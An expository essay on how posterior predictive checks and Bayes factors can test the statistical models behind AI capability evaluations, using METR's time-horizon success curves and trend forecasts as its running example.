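# Posterior predictive checks and Bayes factors as tests of the statistical models behind AI capability evaluations

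## The statistical models inside a capability evaluation, and how they can be wrong

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system, meaning a language model or an agent built on one, can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, record which ones it completes, and use the results to calculate an ability score, compare the system with human workers or make a forecast. Each of these uses requires a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions that assigns a probability to every result the evaluation could have produced. If those assumptions are wrong, the score or forecast can be wrong too, however carefully the evaluators ran the tests.

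Statisticians have several ways to check such assumptions. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. A Bayes factor compares two models by how probable the observed data are under each. A held-out score measures how well a fitted model predicts results that the analyst left out of the fitting. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same evaluation, and following one real evaluation from raw results to forecast helps show why.

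### From runs to a success curve

The example is the time-horizon work of the research non-profit METR, which was introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, at eight hours, is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the public data and counted 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of related tasks.

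METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a scoring program marks every run as a pass or a fail. The resulting table has a row for each run, listing the system, the task, the run number, the task's length for a human, and a one for a pass or a zero for a fail.

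Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that even a simple average of an AI system's right and wrong answers rests on a theory of capability, because it treats every question as equally informative. Any claim about ability based on those answers requires assumptions. A statistical model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them.

Suppose a system attempts a task eight times and passes six. If every run succeeds independently with the same unknown probability p, the probability of that particular sequence of passes and fails is p⁶(1 − p)². With the results held fixed, this expression is a function of p called the likelihood. It is about 0.011 at p = 0.75 and about 0.004 at p = 0.5, so the results are nearly three times as probable if p is 0.75.

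A Bayesian analyst also writes down a prior, a distribution over p that expresses what seemed plausible before the runs. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over p in the light of the results:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (likelihood averaged over the prior)

A flat prior treats every p from zero to one as equally plausible. With this prior, the posterior in this example has a mean of 0.7 and a central 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.93, which is wide because there are only eight runs. The divisor, called the marginal likelihood, only rescales the posterior here, but analysts also use it to build Bayes factors.

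With 228 tasks and 26 systems there are almost six thousand such probabilities. An analyst who estimated each of them separately would learn nothing about a task outside the suite. METR ties them together with a success curve, which gives an AI system's chance of solving a task as a function of the task's length for humans:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits for each AI system. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between zero and one. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the human task length at which the system has even odds of success. The slope β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For a system with h of one hour and β of 1 (in natural logarithms), the curve gives 80% success on 15-minute tasks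 and 20% on four-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty, but it is easy to misread as the time an AI system spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

To fit the curve, METR finds the h and β that maximise the log-likelihood over all the tasks, giving less weight to each task in a large family. This produces a single best pair of values, with error bars from repeating the fit on resampled data. A Bayesian version would put priors on h and β and produce a posterior. Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which had the same effect as a normal prior on β centred on zero and made every curve flatter. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. These systems were nearest the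 top of the task suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

### Ability, difficulty and the item response model

METR's curve is a relative of a model that psychometricians, who study the measurement of human abilities, have long used for examinations. In the two-parameter item response model, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The two parameters in the name are a and b, one pair for every question. The analyst learns all of these numbers from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which leaves the scale arbitrary: add ten to every ability and every difficulty, and no probability changes.

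Replacing θ with log h and b with log t gives METR's formula, except that the slope belongs to the AI system instead of the task. A larger difference is that Kwa and colleagues take difficulty from the human timings instead of estimating it from the AI systems' results. This gives the scale an easily understood unit, minutes of human work, but adds the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead estimates difficulty from AI systems' results. As Nguyen and Fithian describe it, the index leaves ability unanchored, so it can merge many benchmarks into a single number, but that number is harder to interpret.

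### From time horizons to a forecast

A horizon describes one AI system. For a forecast, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend model, in their case a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = c + g × release date

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiplications, so a straight line means a constant doubling time of log 2 divided by g. An earlier estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. METR (2026) estimated 196 days, using a larger task suite for newer systems and keeping the old estimates for the earliest systems.

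The forecast is the same line drawn further to the right. The horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, was 110 minutes, and a month of human work is 167 hours. The gap is a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings, which at 207 days each take a little under four years and end around the close of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. (The sum lands near the early end because o3 sat above the fitted line.)

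Cotra (2026) describes a shorter forecast of this kind in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. By early March a new system had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Cotra also noted that the 95% interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

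So a forecast of this kind rests on two statistical models, with the second fitted to the output of the first. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in fitting the success curves. The straight line then treats each estimated horizon as a fixed data point. The thousands of runs behind the success curves yield only a handful of points for fitting the trend, one for each of 12 frontier systems in the original paper.

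### What it means for the model to be wrong

In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) defines a statistical model as correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if no setting does. This definition is strict enough that a curve can pass close to every data point and still be misspecified.

This differs from a poorly chosen prior because a prior's influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally do not fix a misspecified model, as Jewson notes. The posterior still narrows, but around the wrong parameter setting that comes closest to the truth, and its 95% intervals may no longer contain the target value 95% of the time. A time horizon can therefore have narrow error bars and still be wrong in a way that another thousand runs would not fix. This can happen at three places in the chain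 from runs to forecast.

The logistic success curve implies that failure on very short tasks is almost impossible. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts one failure in about 8,600 attempts at a five-second question. If the system actually misreads one such question in a hundred, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, because the likelihood heavily penalizes failures to which the curve gives almost no probability. This shifts the estimated horizon, even though the tasks responsible are hours shorter than the horizon. The curve also treats human times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) relaxed this assumption in one of several reanalyses.

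The fitting also assumes that runs are independent. It treats eight runs at one task as eight tosses of a coin whose bias depends only on the task's length. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For tasks near the horizon, the model predicts success about half the time, and eight tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only once in 128 tries. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are for an AI system, so a second run at the same task mostly adds little information to the first.

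Jo and Wilson trace part of this dependence to AI systems' sensitivity to phrasing, formatting and context. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, so an unlucky wording lowers the system's chance of success on every run. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" but add that the success curves could still be right. An average success rate can be accurate even when the runs behind it are dependent. The uncertainty estimate suffers first, because eight dependent runs carry less information than eight independent ones. METR's resampling partly addresses this problem by redrawing whole families and tasks as well as single runs.

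**The item response model reduces ability to one number.** A system with a higher θ has better odds on every task whose discrimination is positive. Yet in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch index, but 164 and 167 on software engineering alone. Gaps of two or three points could be noise, but if they are real, no single θ for each system can reproduce both. METR's version is slightly more flexible because systems with different slopes have curves that cross, but the order then depends on a task's length and never on its subject.

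**The trend model.** Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 200 days. If that pace holds, the next ten doublings will take 2,000 days. If each doubling after the next takes 10% less time than the one before, they will take about 1,300 days, and the horizon will pass every finite value by day 2,000. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name disagreement over this kind of acceleration as a major weakness of forecasts that start from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions. METR defends its exponential trend on the ground that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves it tried, which is a reason to prefer it to those curves over that period.

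Ordinary regression also treats the errors in the line's points as unrelated, but every system faces the same tasks, so an unusually easy batch of long tasks raises many horizons together. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the slope deserves more trust than any single horizon. Their conclusion is reasonable as long as the shared error affects old and new systems alike, but that assumption is in doubt at the right-hand edge of the plot, where the forecast begins. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

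### When the truth is not on the list

An analyst who suspects misspecification will usually compare several candidate models, such as a logistic curve and a more flexible one, or a straight trend and a bending one. The value of the comparison depends on whether one of the candidates is the process that generated the data. Statisticians call the situation M-closed if one is, though the analyst doesn't know which, and M-open if none is. According to Jewson, Bernardo and Smith coined the term "M-open" in 1994 for cases in which people apply Bayes' rule to a model they know is misspecified.

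Capability evaluation is M-open, meaning that the true model is not among the candidates. Whether an AI system repairs a piece of software depends on its training, its tools, the wording of the instructions and the particular bug, and nobody supposes that these combine into a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. A longer list of candidates would help, and some of them may be very good approximations, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified. Nguyen and Fithian also see no a priori reason to expect longer tasks to follow the roughly linear relation between log human time and difficulty that holds in the present suite.

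Finding the best candidate model is enough in an M-closed problem, because the best candidate is the true one. In an M-open problem, the best candidate may be excellent or merely less bad than the others. A policymaker about to act on a forecast for 2029 needs to know which, so the analyst needs a method that can detect when all the candidates are inadequate.

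## The case for checking whether a model reproduces its data

Suppose an investigator uses Bayes' rule to compare three models and gets probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third model looks almost certain to be right. But suppose the investigator didn't think of a fourth model that, given the data, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If the investigator had included it, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001.

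In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) used these numbers to argue that Bayes' rule can rank the models on a list without showing that the top-ranked one is safe to adopt. Box thought the investigator could probably have caught the mistake without thinking of the fourth model, because comparing the data with the third model's predictions might have revealed a poor fit and even given some clues about what the fourth model looked like.

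Box concluded that scientists need two kinds of inference. In estimation, they assume a model and use Bayes' rule to work out the probable values of its parameters. In criticism, they question the model itself by comparing the observed data with other data it could have produced. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, had already split the mathematics of a Bayesian model into one part for each task. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, also argued against the common view that a Bayesian should put all the effort into specifying one model and let every conclusion follow automatically. Rubin wanted Bayesians' tools to include calculations of how often a result would occur across repeated datasets.

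### The steps of a posterior predictive check

Suppose an AI system makes eight runs at each of 12 tasks that each take a human about two hours. It passes all eight runs on four of the tasks, fails all eight on another four, and passes four of the eight on each of the remaining four. In total, it passes 48 of 96 runs. METR described a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon.

A success curve depends only on task length, so here it gives every run the same probability of passing, p. With a flat prior, the posterior for p has a mean of 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.60. The analyst wants to know whether this fitted model could have produced such lopsided results, and chooses as the discrepancy statistic the number of tasks on which all eight runs came out the same way. In the observed data that number is eight. The check then goes like this:

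1. Draw a value of p from the posterior, say 0.53.
2. Simulate 96 runs with that probability of passing, eight for each task. This is one replicated dataset.
3. Count the tasks on which all eight simulated runs agree.
4. Repeat thousands of times, with a new draw of p each time, and compare the counts with the observed eight.

Under this model, all eight runs at a task agree only about 1% of the time, so almost 90% of replicated datasets contain no task whose runs all agree. Even 10,000 replications would almost certainly not include a dataset with eight such tasks.

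The analyst draws a new p each time because the data leave p uncertain, whereas a classical test might simply fix it at the best estimate. If y is the observed data, y_rep the replicated data and θ the model's parameters (here only p), the replicated data follow the posterior predictive distribution:

Pr(y_rep | y) = ∫ Pr(y_rep | θ) × posterior(θ) dθ

The posterior predictive p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the discrepancy statistic T is at least as large as the observed value:

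p-value = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to statistics that depend on the parameters as well as the data. One example is a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the number of passes on each task and the number expected under p, after scaling each gap by the variation that chance alone would produce. For every draw of p, the analyst calculates this sum for both the observed and the replicated data, then records how often the replicated sum is at least as large. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman recalls that the idea began as a way to find a comparison distribution for a chi-squared statistic. He also recalls that various journals rejected the paper before *Statistica Sinica* published it.

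The analyst must also decide what to hold fixed when simulating replicated data. If the model gives each task its own difficulty, the analyst can keep the estimated difficulties and simulate new runs on the same 12 tasks, or draw new difficulties and simulate results on 12 new tasks of the same kind. The second option is closer to what a forecaster needs, since people will use future AI systems on tasks outside the suite.

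### What the p-value means

A very low p-value means that data as extreme as these, on the chosen feature, would be very improbable if the model were true. A high one means only that the feature is unsurprising under the model. Neither is the probability that the model is true. (Whether the p-values are properly calibrated is a separate dispute.)

A moderate or high p-value can be weak evidence for a model, as a second check on the same 12 tasks shows. If the analyst had used the total number of passes as the discrepancy statistic, the replicated totals would centre on 48, the observed total, and the p-value would be about one half. But the analyst estimated the pass probability p from that total, so the agreement is almost automatic and would be just as good if the tasks differed enormously in difficulty. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) argue more generally in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian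 statistics* that a high p-value supports a model only to the extent that the check would have given a low one if the model were wrong.

The p-value doesn't measure how much a fault matters either. With enough runs, even a trivial departure from the model produces a tiny p-value. Gelman and Shalizi mention the statistical folklore that a chi-squared statistic is ultimately a measure of sample size.

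Partly for these reasons, they prefer graphs. An analyst can plot the observed data and a dozen replicated datasets in the same way and look for differences. In the 12-task example, each plot might have a bar for every task showing how many of its eight runs passed. Most bars in the replicated plots would be near the middle, while a third of the observed bars would reach eight and another third would be at zero. The comparison shows how the model misfits the data as well as that it does, and suggests that the tasks differ in difficulty.

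Gelman and Shalizi describe a case from research on American voters. Gelman and colleagues fitted a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The new model also failed when they applied it to the 2008 election and tried to separate ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

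People can see patterns in pure noise, so Box still wanted some reference to the noise level to back up the graphs. But he saw a predictive check as a rough assessment of signal against noise that helps a scientist decide which oddities to pursue, never as a formal test with a fixed threshold.

### Box's version, which simulates from the prior

In Box's own check, the analyst draws parameters from the prior without first fitting the model to the data, simulates data from them, and asks whether the observed data look unusual compared with the simulated data. The later method draws the parameters from the posterior instead.

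Box's example has ten pass-or-fail trials and a prior for the success rate with a mean of 0.2, about as informative as 20 earlier trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, because the outcomes no more probable than three have a combined probability of about 0.49. For eight successes, the corresponding probability is 0.0013, so either the prior is wrong or something very unlikely has happened. Bayes' rule would still produce a posterior, with a mean of 0.4, and the calculation would not reveal the conflict between the prior and the data.

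A posterior predictive check on the same eight successes is milder because fitting has already moved the model towards the data. The fitted model gives eight or more successes a probability of about 0.026, some 20 times higher than before fitting. Box's check tests the prior and the rest of the model together, before fitting. The posterior check tests the fitted model, so it can pass a model whose prior was poor as long as the data have largely overridden that prior. It may be the more useful test for an evaluator who mainly cares about the fitted success curve.

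Box's check also depends heavily on how informative the prior is. With a flat prior on the success rate, all 11 possible outcomes of ten trials are equally probable, so no number of successes can look surprising.

Box calculates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the observed data. He compares it with the probabilities the same model gives to other possible datasets, whereas a Bayes factor compares it with another model's marginal likelihood. Box's check therefore depends on which other datasets were possible. Suppose one evaluator decides to run a task ten times and sees eight passes, while another decides to continue until the eighth pass, which comes on the tenth run. If they share a prior, they get the same posterior, but their predictive checks differ because the two plans could have produced different datasets. Box thought this was appropriate because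 criticism concerns whether the model would have produced such a sample at all.

### Why updating stays inside the list

Gelman and Shalizi turned these ideas into a general argument about what Bayesian updating can find out. The probability of a candidate model Mₖ after seeing the data is

Pr(Mₖ | y) = Pr(Mₖ) Pr(y | Mₖ) ÷ Σⱼ Pr(Mⱼ) Pr(y | Mⱼ)

The calculation divides probability among only the models that the analyst wrote down, so their probabilities add up to one whatever the data are. If every model fits terribly, the least terrible can still end up with nearly all the probability. A model missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data will raise it.

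The same thing happens to the parameter values within a single model. Gelman and Shalizi cite a result that, under fairly mild conditions and apart from a rescaling, the posterior after n observations is roughly

posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) measures how far the model with parameters θ is from the real process, and d* is the smallest distance that any setting of the parameters achieves. The formula depends only on the difference between them, so for given differences, the posterior narrows in the same way whether the best setting is nearly right (d* close to zero) or badly wrong (d* large). An analyst in an M-open problem most needs to know the size of d*, but can't learn it from how the posterior narrows.

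If the list includes "none of the above", Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Nobody knows how to calculate this, because the hypothesis makes no definite predictions. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate it, including it would generally change the other probabilities substantially.

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that updating among candidate models can't reveal that all of them fail, so the analyst has to discover this by deducing what each model implies and testing it. Each model implies that certain kinds of data will be rare. The analyst uses simulation to work out which kinds, then checks whether the observed data are among them. Because the implications are probabilistic, a mismatch is evidence against the model but doesn't strictly refute it. The check doesn't require a rival model, however. Gelman and Shalizi give the example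 of physics at the start of the twentieth century, when the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect had already revealed problems with Newtonian physics, although relativity and quantum mechanics were not yet available to replace it.

Proponents of posterior predictive checks assume that every model in social science is false and that enough data would reject any of them. They are therefore more interested in how a model fails, and whether the failure undermines the conclusions people draw from it. An analyst should therefore choose a discrepancy statistic that is sensitive to the errors that would most distort those conclusions.

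Their example is a study of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. Gelman and a co-author began with the usual assumption that redistricting shifts the partisan bias of a state legislature by a constant amount. On a graph, this would give parallel lines for states that redrew their districts and states that didn't. When they plotted the data, the lines were far from parallel. Bias tended to persist where the districts stayed the same, while the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards zero, whichever party had been ahead. A model with parallel lines could not represent that effect, and the researchers saw this in the plot before they had specified any alternative model.

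Gelman and Shalizi therefore see little use in asking how probable it is that a model is true, since for most models they would put that probability at zero before seeing any data. They also have a technical objection, which Gelman illustrates in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* with a parameter that the data determine well and that has a normal prior centred on zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 hardly affects the estimate. But if the estimate is close to zero, the change cuts the model's marginal likelihood, and therefore its probability relative to other models, about tenfold. When two models seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi would usually rather build a larger model that contains both as special cases than choose between them.

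### Kruschke's richer model and Mayo's severe tests

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need posterior predictive checks to look beyond the models they started with, but objects to relying on the p-value. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional large outliers, then fitted a straight line with normally distributed noise. The bend was visible on a graph. Yet a statistic meant to capture it, based on the two end points and the two middle ones, gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to normally justify rejecting the line. When Kruschke fitted a larger model that included curvature and allowed for outliers, the 95% interval for the curvature ran from 0.201 to 0.258, which excluded zero.

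Kruschke then looked for faults in this larger model, which had the same form as the one that generated the data. Some of the outliers seemed to form a twist, and a statistic built around the twist gave a p-value of 0.032, which by the usual standard would mean rejecting a correct model.

Both results depend heavily on the choice of statistic. The first statistic used only four of the 50 points, and the outliers had inflated the fitted noise so much that the scatter in the replicated datasets hid the bend. The second was deliberately cherry-picked, but the warning is fair because real analysts also choose statistics after looking at their data. Kruschke advises analysts to skip the p-value and, once a graph suggests a pattern, to add that pattern to the model and estimate its size. For the 12 tasks, this would mean giving each task its own difficulty and adding a parameter for how much the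 difficulties vary. An estimate of that variation would be more useful than a p-value of nearly zero.

The two sides differ little in practice. Gelman and Shalizi also expand a model after it fails a check, and Kruschke accepts that the analyst must compare the expanded model with the data again, repeating the cycle until the fit is good enough for the purpose. They disagree over whether noticing a misfit is itself Bayesian. Kruschke suggests that it could be, because some theories in cognitive science treat perception as Bayesian inference over a large mental stock of patterns. A commenter on Gelman's blog similarly argued that calling a mismatch serious amounts to judging that some other model would do much better. Gelman replied that viewing model checking as an approximation to Bayesian inference might be fruitful, but that this did not describe Gelman's actual work, which involved no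 probabilities for the competing hypotheses.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, welcomes the non-Bayesian element. She judges a claim by whether it has survived severe tests, ones that would very probably have exposed an error if there was one. In *Gelman at the PSA*, Mayo (2016) argues that posterior predictive p-values follow essentially this reasoning. Of the two checks on the 12 tasks, counting the tasks with unanimous results is a severe test of whether tasks differ in difficulty, while matching the total number of passes doesn't test this at all. In an abstract that Mayo reproduces, Gelman responds similarly to the complaint that predictive checks have low power. He says that a check that can hardly fail isn't a problem, because it means the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically.

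Mayo also cautions that a single low p-value doesn't yet falsify a scientific claim. Following the statistician Ronald Fisher, Mayo requires researchers to show that they can produce the significant result reliably. Even then, the argument proceeds in stages. In 2002, large randomised trials of hormone replacement therapy led researchers first to reject the hypothesis that the treatment made no difference to heart disease, because it increased the risk, and then to reject the widely accepted claim that it was protective. An evaluator who found unanimous results on eight of 12 tasks would similarly need to see the pattern on other tasks and with other AI systems before concluding that task length is generally a poor guide to difficulty. The result would also not explain why the tasks differ. Some might have unclear instructions, for instance, or need a tool that the system lacks, and an evaluator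 would have to test those explanations separately.

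## The case for Bayes factors

The predictive check on the 12 tasks showed that a single pass probability almost certainly didn't produce such lopsided results, but it didn't show which model the evaluator should use instead. One candidate gives each task its own pass probability. It fits much better, but it has 12 parameters instead of one, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. A Bayes factor accounts for the extra parameters. With flat priors on all the probabilities, it favours the 12-parameter model by about 90 billion to one.

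### From marginal likelihood to odds

The calculation starts with the marginal likelihood, the divisor in Bayes' rule. For a model M with parameters θ it is

Pr(y | M) = ∫ Pr(y | θ, M) × prior(θ | M) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all parameter settings, weighted by their prior probability. In principle, an analyst could estimate it by drawing thousands of settings from the prior, computing the likelihood of each and taking the mean.

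To compare two models, the analyst writes Bayes' rule for each and divides one equation by the other. The overall probability of the data cancels, which leaves

Pr(M₁ | y) ÷ Pr(M₀ | y) = [Pr(y | M₁) ÷ Pr(y | M₀)] × [Pr(M₁) ÷ Pr(M₀)]

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 100 in favour of a model over its rival, and the Bayes factor in its favour is 10, the odds become 1 to 10. The rival is still ten times as probable. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard review of the method, traces the name to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, working independently.

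### Why flexibility has a price

Under METR's success curve, an AI system has a 50% chance of passing a task as long as its time horizon. Suppose a system attempts such a task eight times. A fixed model sets the pass probability at one half. A flexible model puts a flat prior on that probability, which makes all nine possible pass counts equally probable.

| Passes out of eight | Probability under fixed model | Probability under flexible model | Bayes factor |
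|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.111 | 2.5 for fixed |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 2.0 for fixed |
| 6 | 0.109 | 0.111 | about 1 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.111 | 3.6 for flexible |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.111 | 28 for flexible |

The flexible model's best fit is always at least as good as the fixed model's, because one half is among its settings. With six passes, its best setting of 0.75 makes the results nearly three times as probable as one half does. Averaging over all the settings removes this advantage, since the others fit worse than 0.75, many of them far worse. With four passes the best fits tie, and the Bayes factor favors the fixed model because it put all its probability on one half, the best-fitting setting. This method doesn't need a separate penalty for extra parameters. A model's probabilities for all possible results must total one, so a model that allows for many different results can't give a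 high probability to each of them.

The same numbers also measure how well each model forecasts the runs. Before the first run, the flexible model gives a pass a probability of 1/2. After one pass this rises to 2/3, after two to 3/4, and so on up to 8/9 for the eighth run. Multiplying the eight forecasts gives 1/9, the figure in the table. The fixed model forecasts 1/2 every time, which gives 1/256. Kass and Raftery point out that a Bayes factor, understood as a comparison of forecasts, doesn't require either model to be true.

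Jeffreys proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors, and Kass and Raftery adjusted them slightly:

| Jeffreys (two categories merged) | Kass and Raftery | Evidence against the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 | Substantial (Jeffreys) or positive (Kass and Raftery) |
| 10 to 100 | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Over 150 | Decisive (Jeffreys) or very strong (Kass and Raftery) |

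Eight straight passes are therefore strong evidence, on either scale, against a 50% chance of passing. The labels are rough descriptions, and the right standard depends on what is at stake. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to one.

### What a Bayes factor can do that a significance test can't

*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) distinguishes belief, which a posterior probability expresses, from evidence, which is whatever in the data changed that belief. A Bayes factor measures the change. It also limits how often chance can mislead the analyst. If one of the two models generated the data, with parameters drawn from its prior, the Bayes factor in favour of the other model averages exactly one over repeated datasets. *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák,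 Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025) discusses this identity, which implies that a factor of 100 or more for the wrong model can occur in at most one dataset in 100.

A Bayes factor can also support the simpler model, whereas a significance test can only fail to reject it. Kass collected the basketball player Larry Bird's shooting record over 44 games. Bird's success rate ranged from 21% to 92%, but a model with the same chance of success on every shot fitted fairly well. The good fit could mean that his chances were constant, or that 44 games were too few to reveal a difference. Kass and Raftery proposed comparing the constant model with one in which the chance varies from game to game. A factor near one would mean that the data couldn't settle the question, and a large factor for the constant model would be evidence that Bird's chances didn't vary between games. An evaluator can use the same comparison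 to test whether an AI system's chance of success varies from task to task.

Bayes factors are less likely than significance tests to reject a useful model merely because the sample is large. Kass and Raftery describe a model that accounted for 99.7% of the deviance (a measure of the variation to be explained) in a sociological dataset of 113,556 cases. A chi-squared test overwhelmingly rejected the model, but the Bayes factor favoured it.

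Many significance tests also require one model to be nested in the other, or a special case of it, as a straight line is of a curve. Raftery compared two models of high-ozone episodes in Houston, one in which they became less frequent gradually and one in which they did so all at once. Neither model is a special case of the other, and Kass and Raftery knew of no conventional test that could compare them, but the Bayes factor was fairly simple to calculate. The exponential and hyperbolic trends that METR compared present a similar problem.

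Finally, Bayes factors require every model in the comparison to make definite predictions. The claim that AI progress is accelerating has no marginal likelihood until someone specifies how much acceleration is plausible, for instance that each doubling of the time horizon takes between 0% and 20% less time than the one before. This prevents proponents from choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data.

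### Should a model go before its replacement arrives?

Jeffreys thought that rejecting a hypothesis accomplished little unless the scientist had something to put in its place. In a passage reproduced in *Alternatives and Models* (2025), he imagines a hypothesis that accounts for 90% of the variation in the data but leaves more unexplained than it should if it were strictly true. The hypothesis is still useful for prediction, and a scientist who discards it has no rule at all. His main example was the law of gravitation. Kass and Raftery report that he thought a modern significance test would have rejected every version of the law at every date in its history. They summarise his view as keeping a model until one with a higher posterior probability is found.

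In *The humble Bayesian*, a reply to Gelman and Shalizi, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) defend comparison on different grounds. In their field, psychology, two rival theories often lead to radically different models, and both models will probably misfit the data in different ways. A researcher couldn't tell from two failed checks which theory had done better. They also argue that a method based on falsification needs a theory of how improbable the data must be under a model before the analyst rejects it.

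Proponents of Bayes factors still consider model checks necessary, both to judge whether conclusions about a model apply to the world and to suggest new candidates. They agree that it would be silly to find odds of a million to one for model A over model B and announce that A is 99.9999% certain to be true, but they attribute the error to the short list of candidates. They recommend reporting only the odds, which don't imply that the list is complete. In Box's example, adding a missing fourth model cut the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001, but its odds against the first stayed at 998 to one.

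Critics reply that Jeffreys was addressing a different question from theirs. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman says that the goal of checking isn't to reject a model. Astronomers who knew that Newton's law was slightly wrong about Mercury could still use it.

The critics have the stronger case on forecasts, because an evaluator whose trend model fits badly doesn't have to either keep or replace it, and can instead widen the forecast's error bars, shorten its range or decline to publish a date. Kass and Raftery themselves agree that it is legitimate to worry that analysts sometimes accept a poor model just because the alternatives are worse, and they see a use for checks in guiding the search for a better one.

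Model checking and model comparison also overlap. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) observe in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* that an analyst who checks five models, finds fault with four and accepts the fifth has already compared them.

### How a vague prior can decide the result

The more serious objection is Gelman's, that a vague prior can change a model's marginal likelihood while barely affecting its estimates. Suppose an analyst adds a bend to a straight trend and estimates it at 2.5 standard errors from zero. A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.012, which would normally count against the straight line. For a Bayes factor, the analyst also needs a prior for the bend. Let it be a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation w times the standard error of the estimate. If z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, the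 Bayes factor for the straight line is

BF₀₁ = √(1 + w²) × exp(−(z²/2) × w²/(1 + w²))

With z = 2.5, the data favour the bend by 5.4 to one at w = 2 and by 2.2 to one at w = 10, but they favour the straight line by 4.4 to one at w = 100 and by 44 to one at w = 1,000. For large w the formula is close to w × exp(−z²/2), which grows without limit. The favoured model changes as w rises from 10 to 1,000, even though the estimated bend changes by less than 1%.

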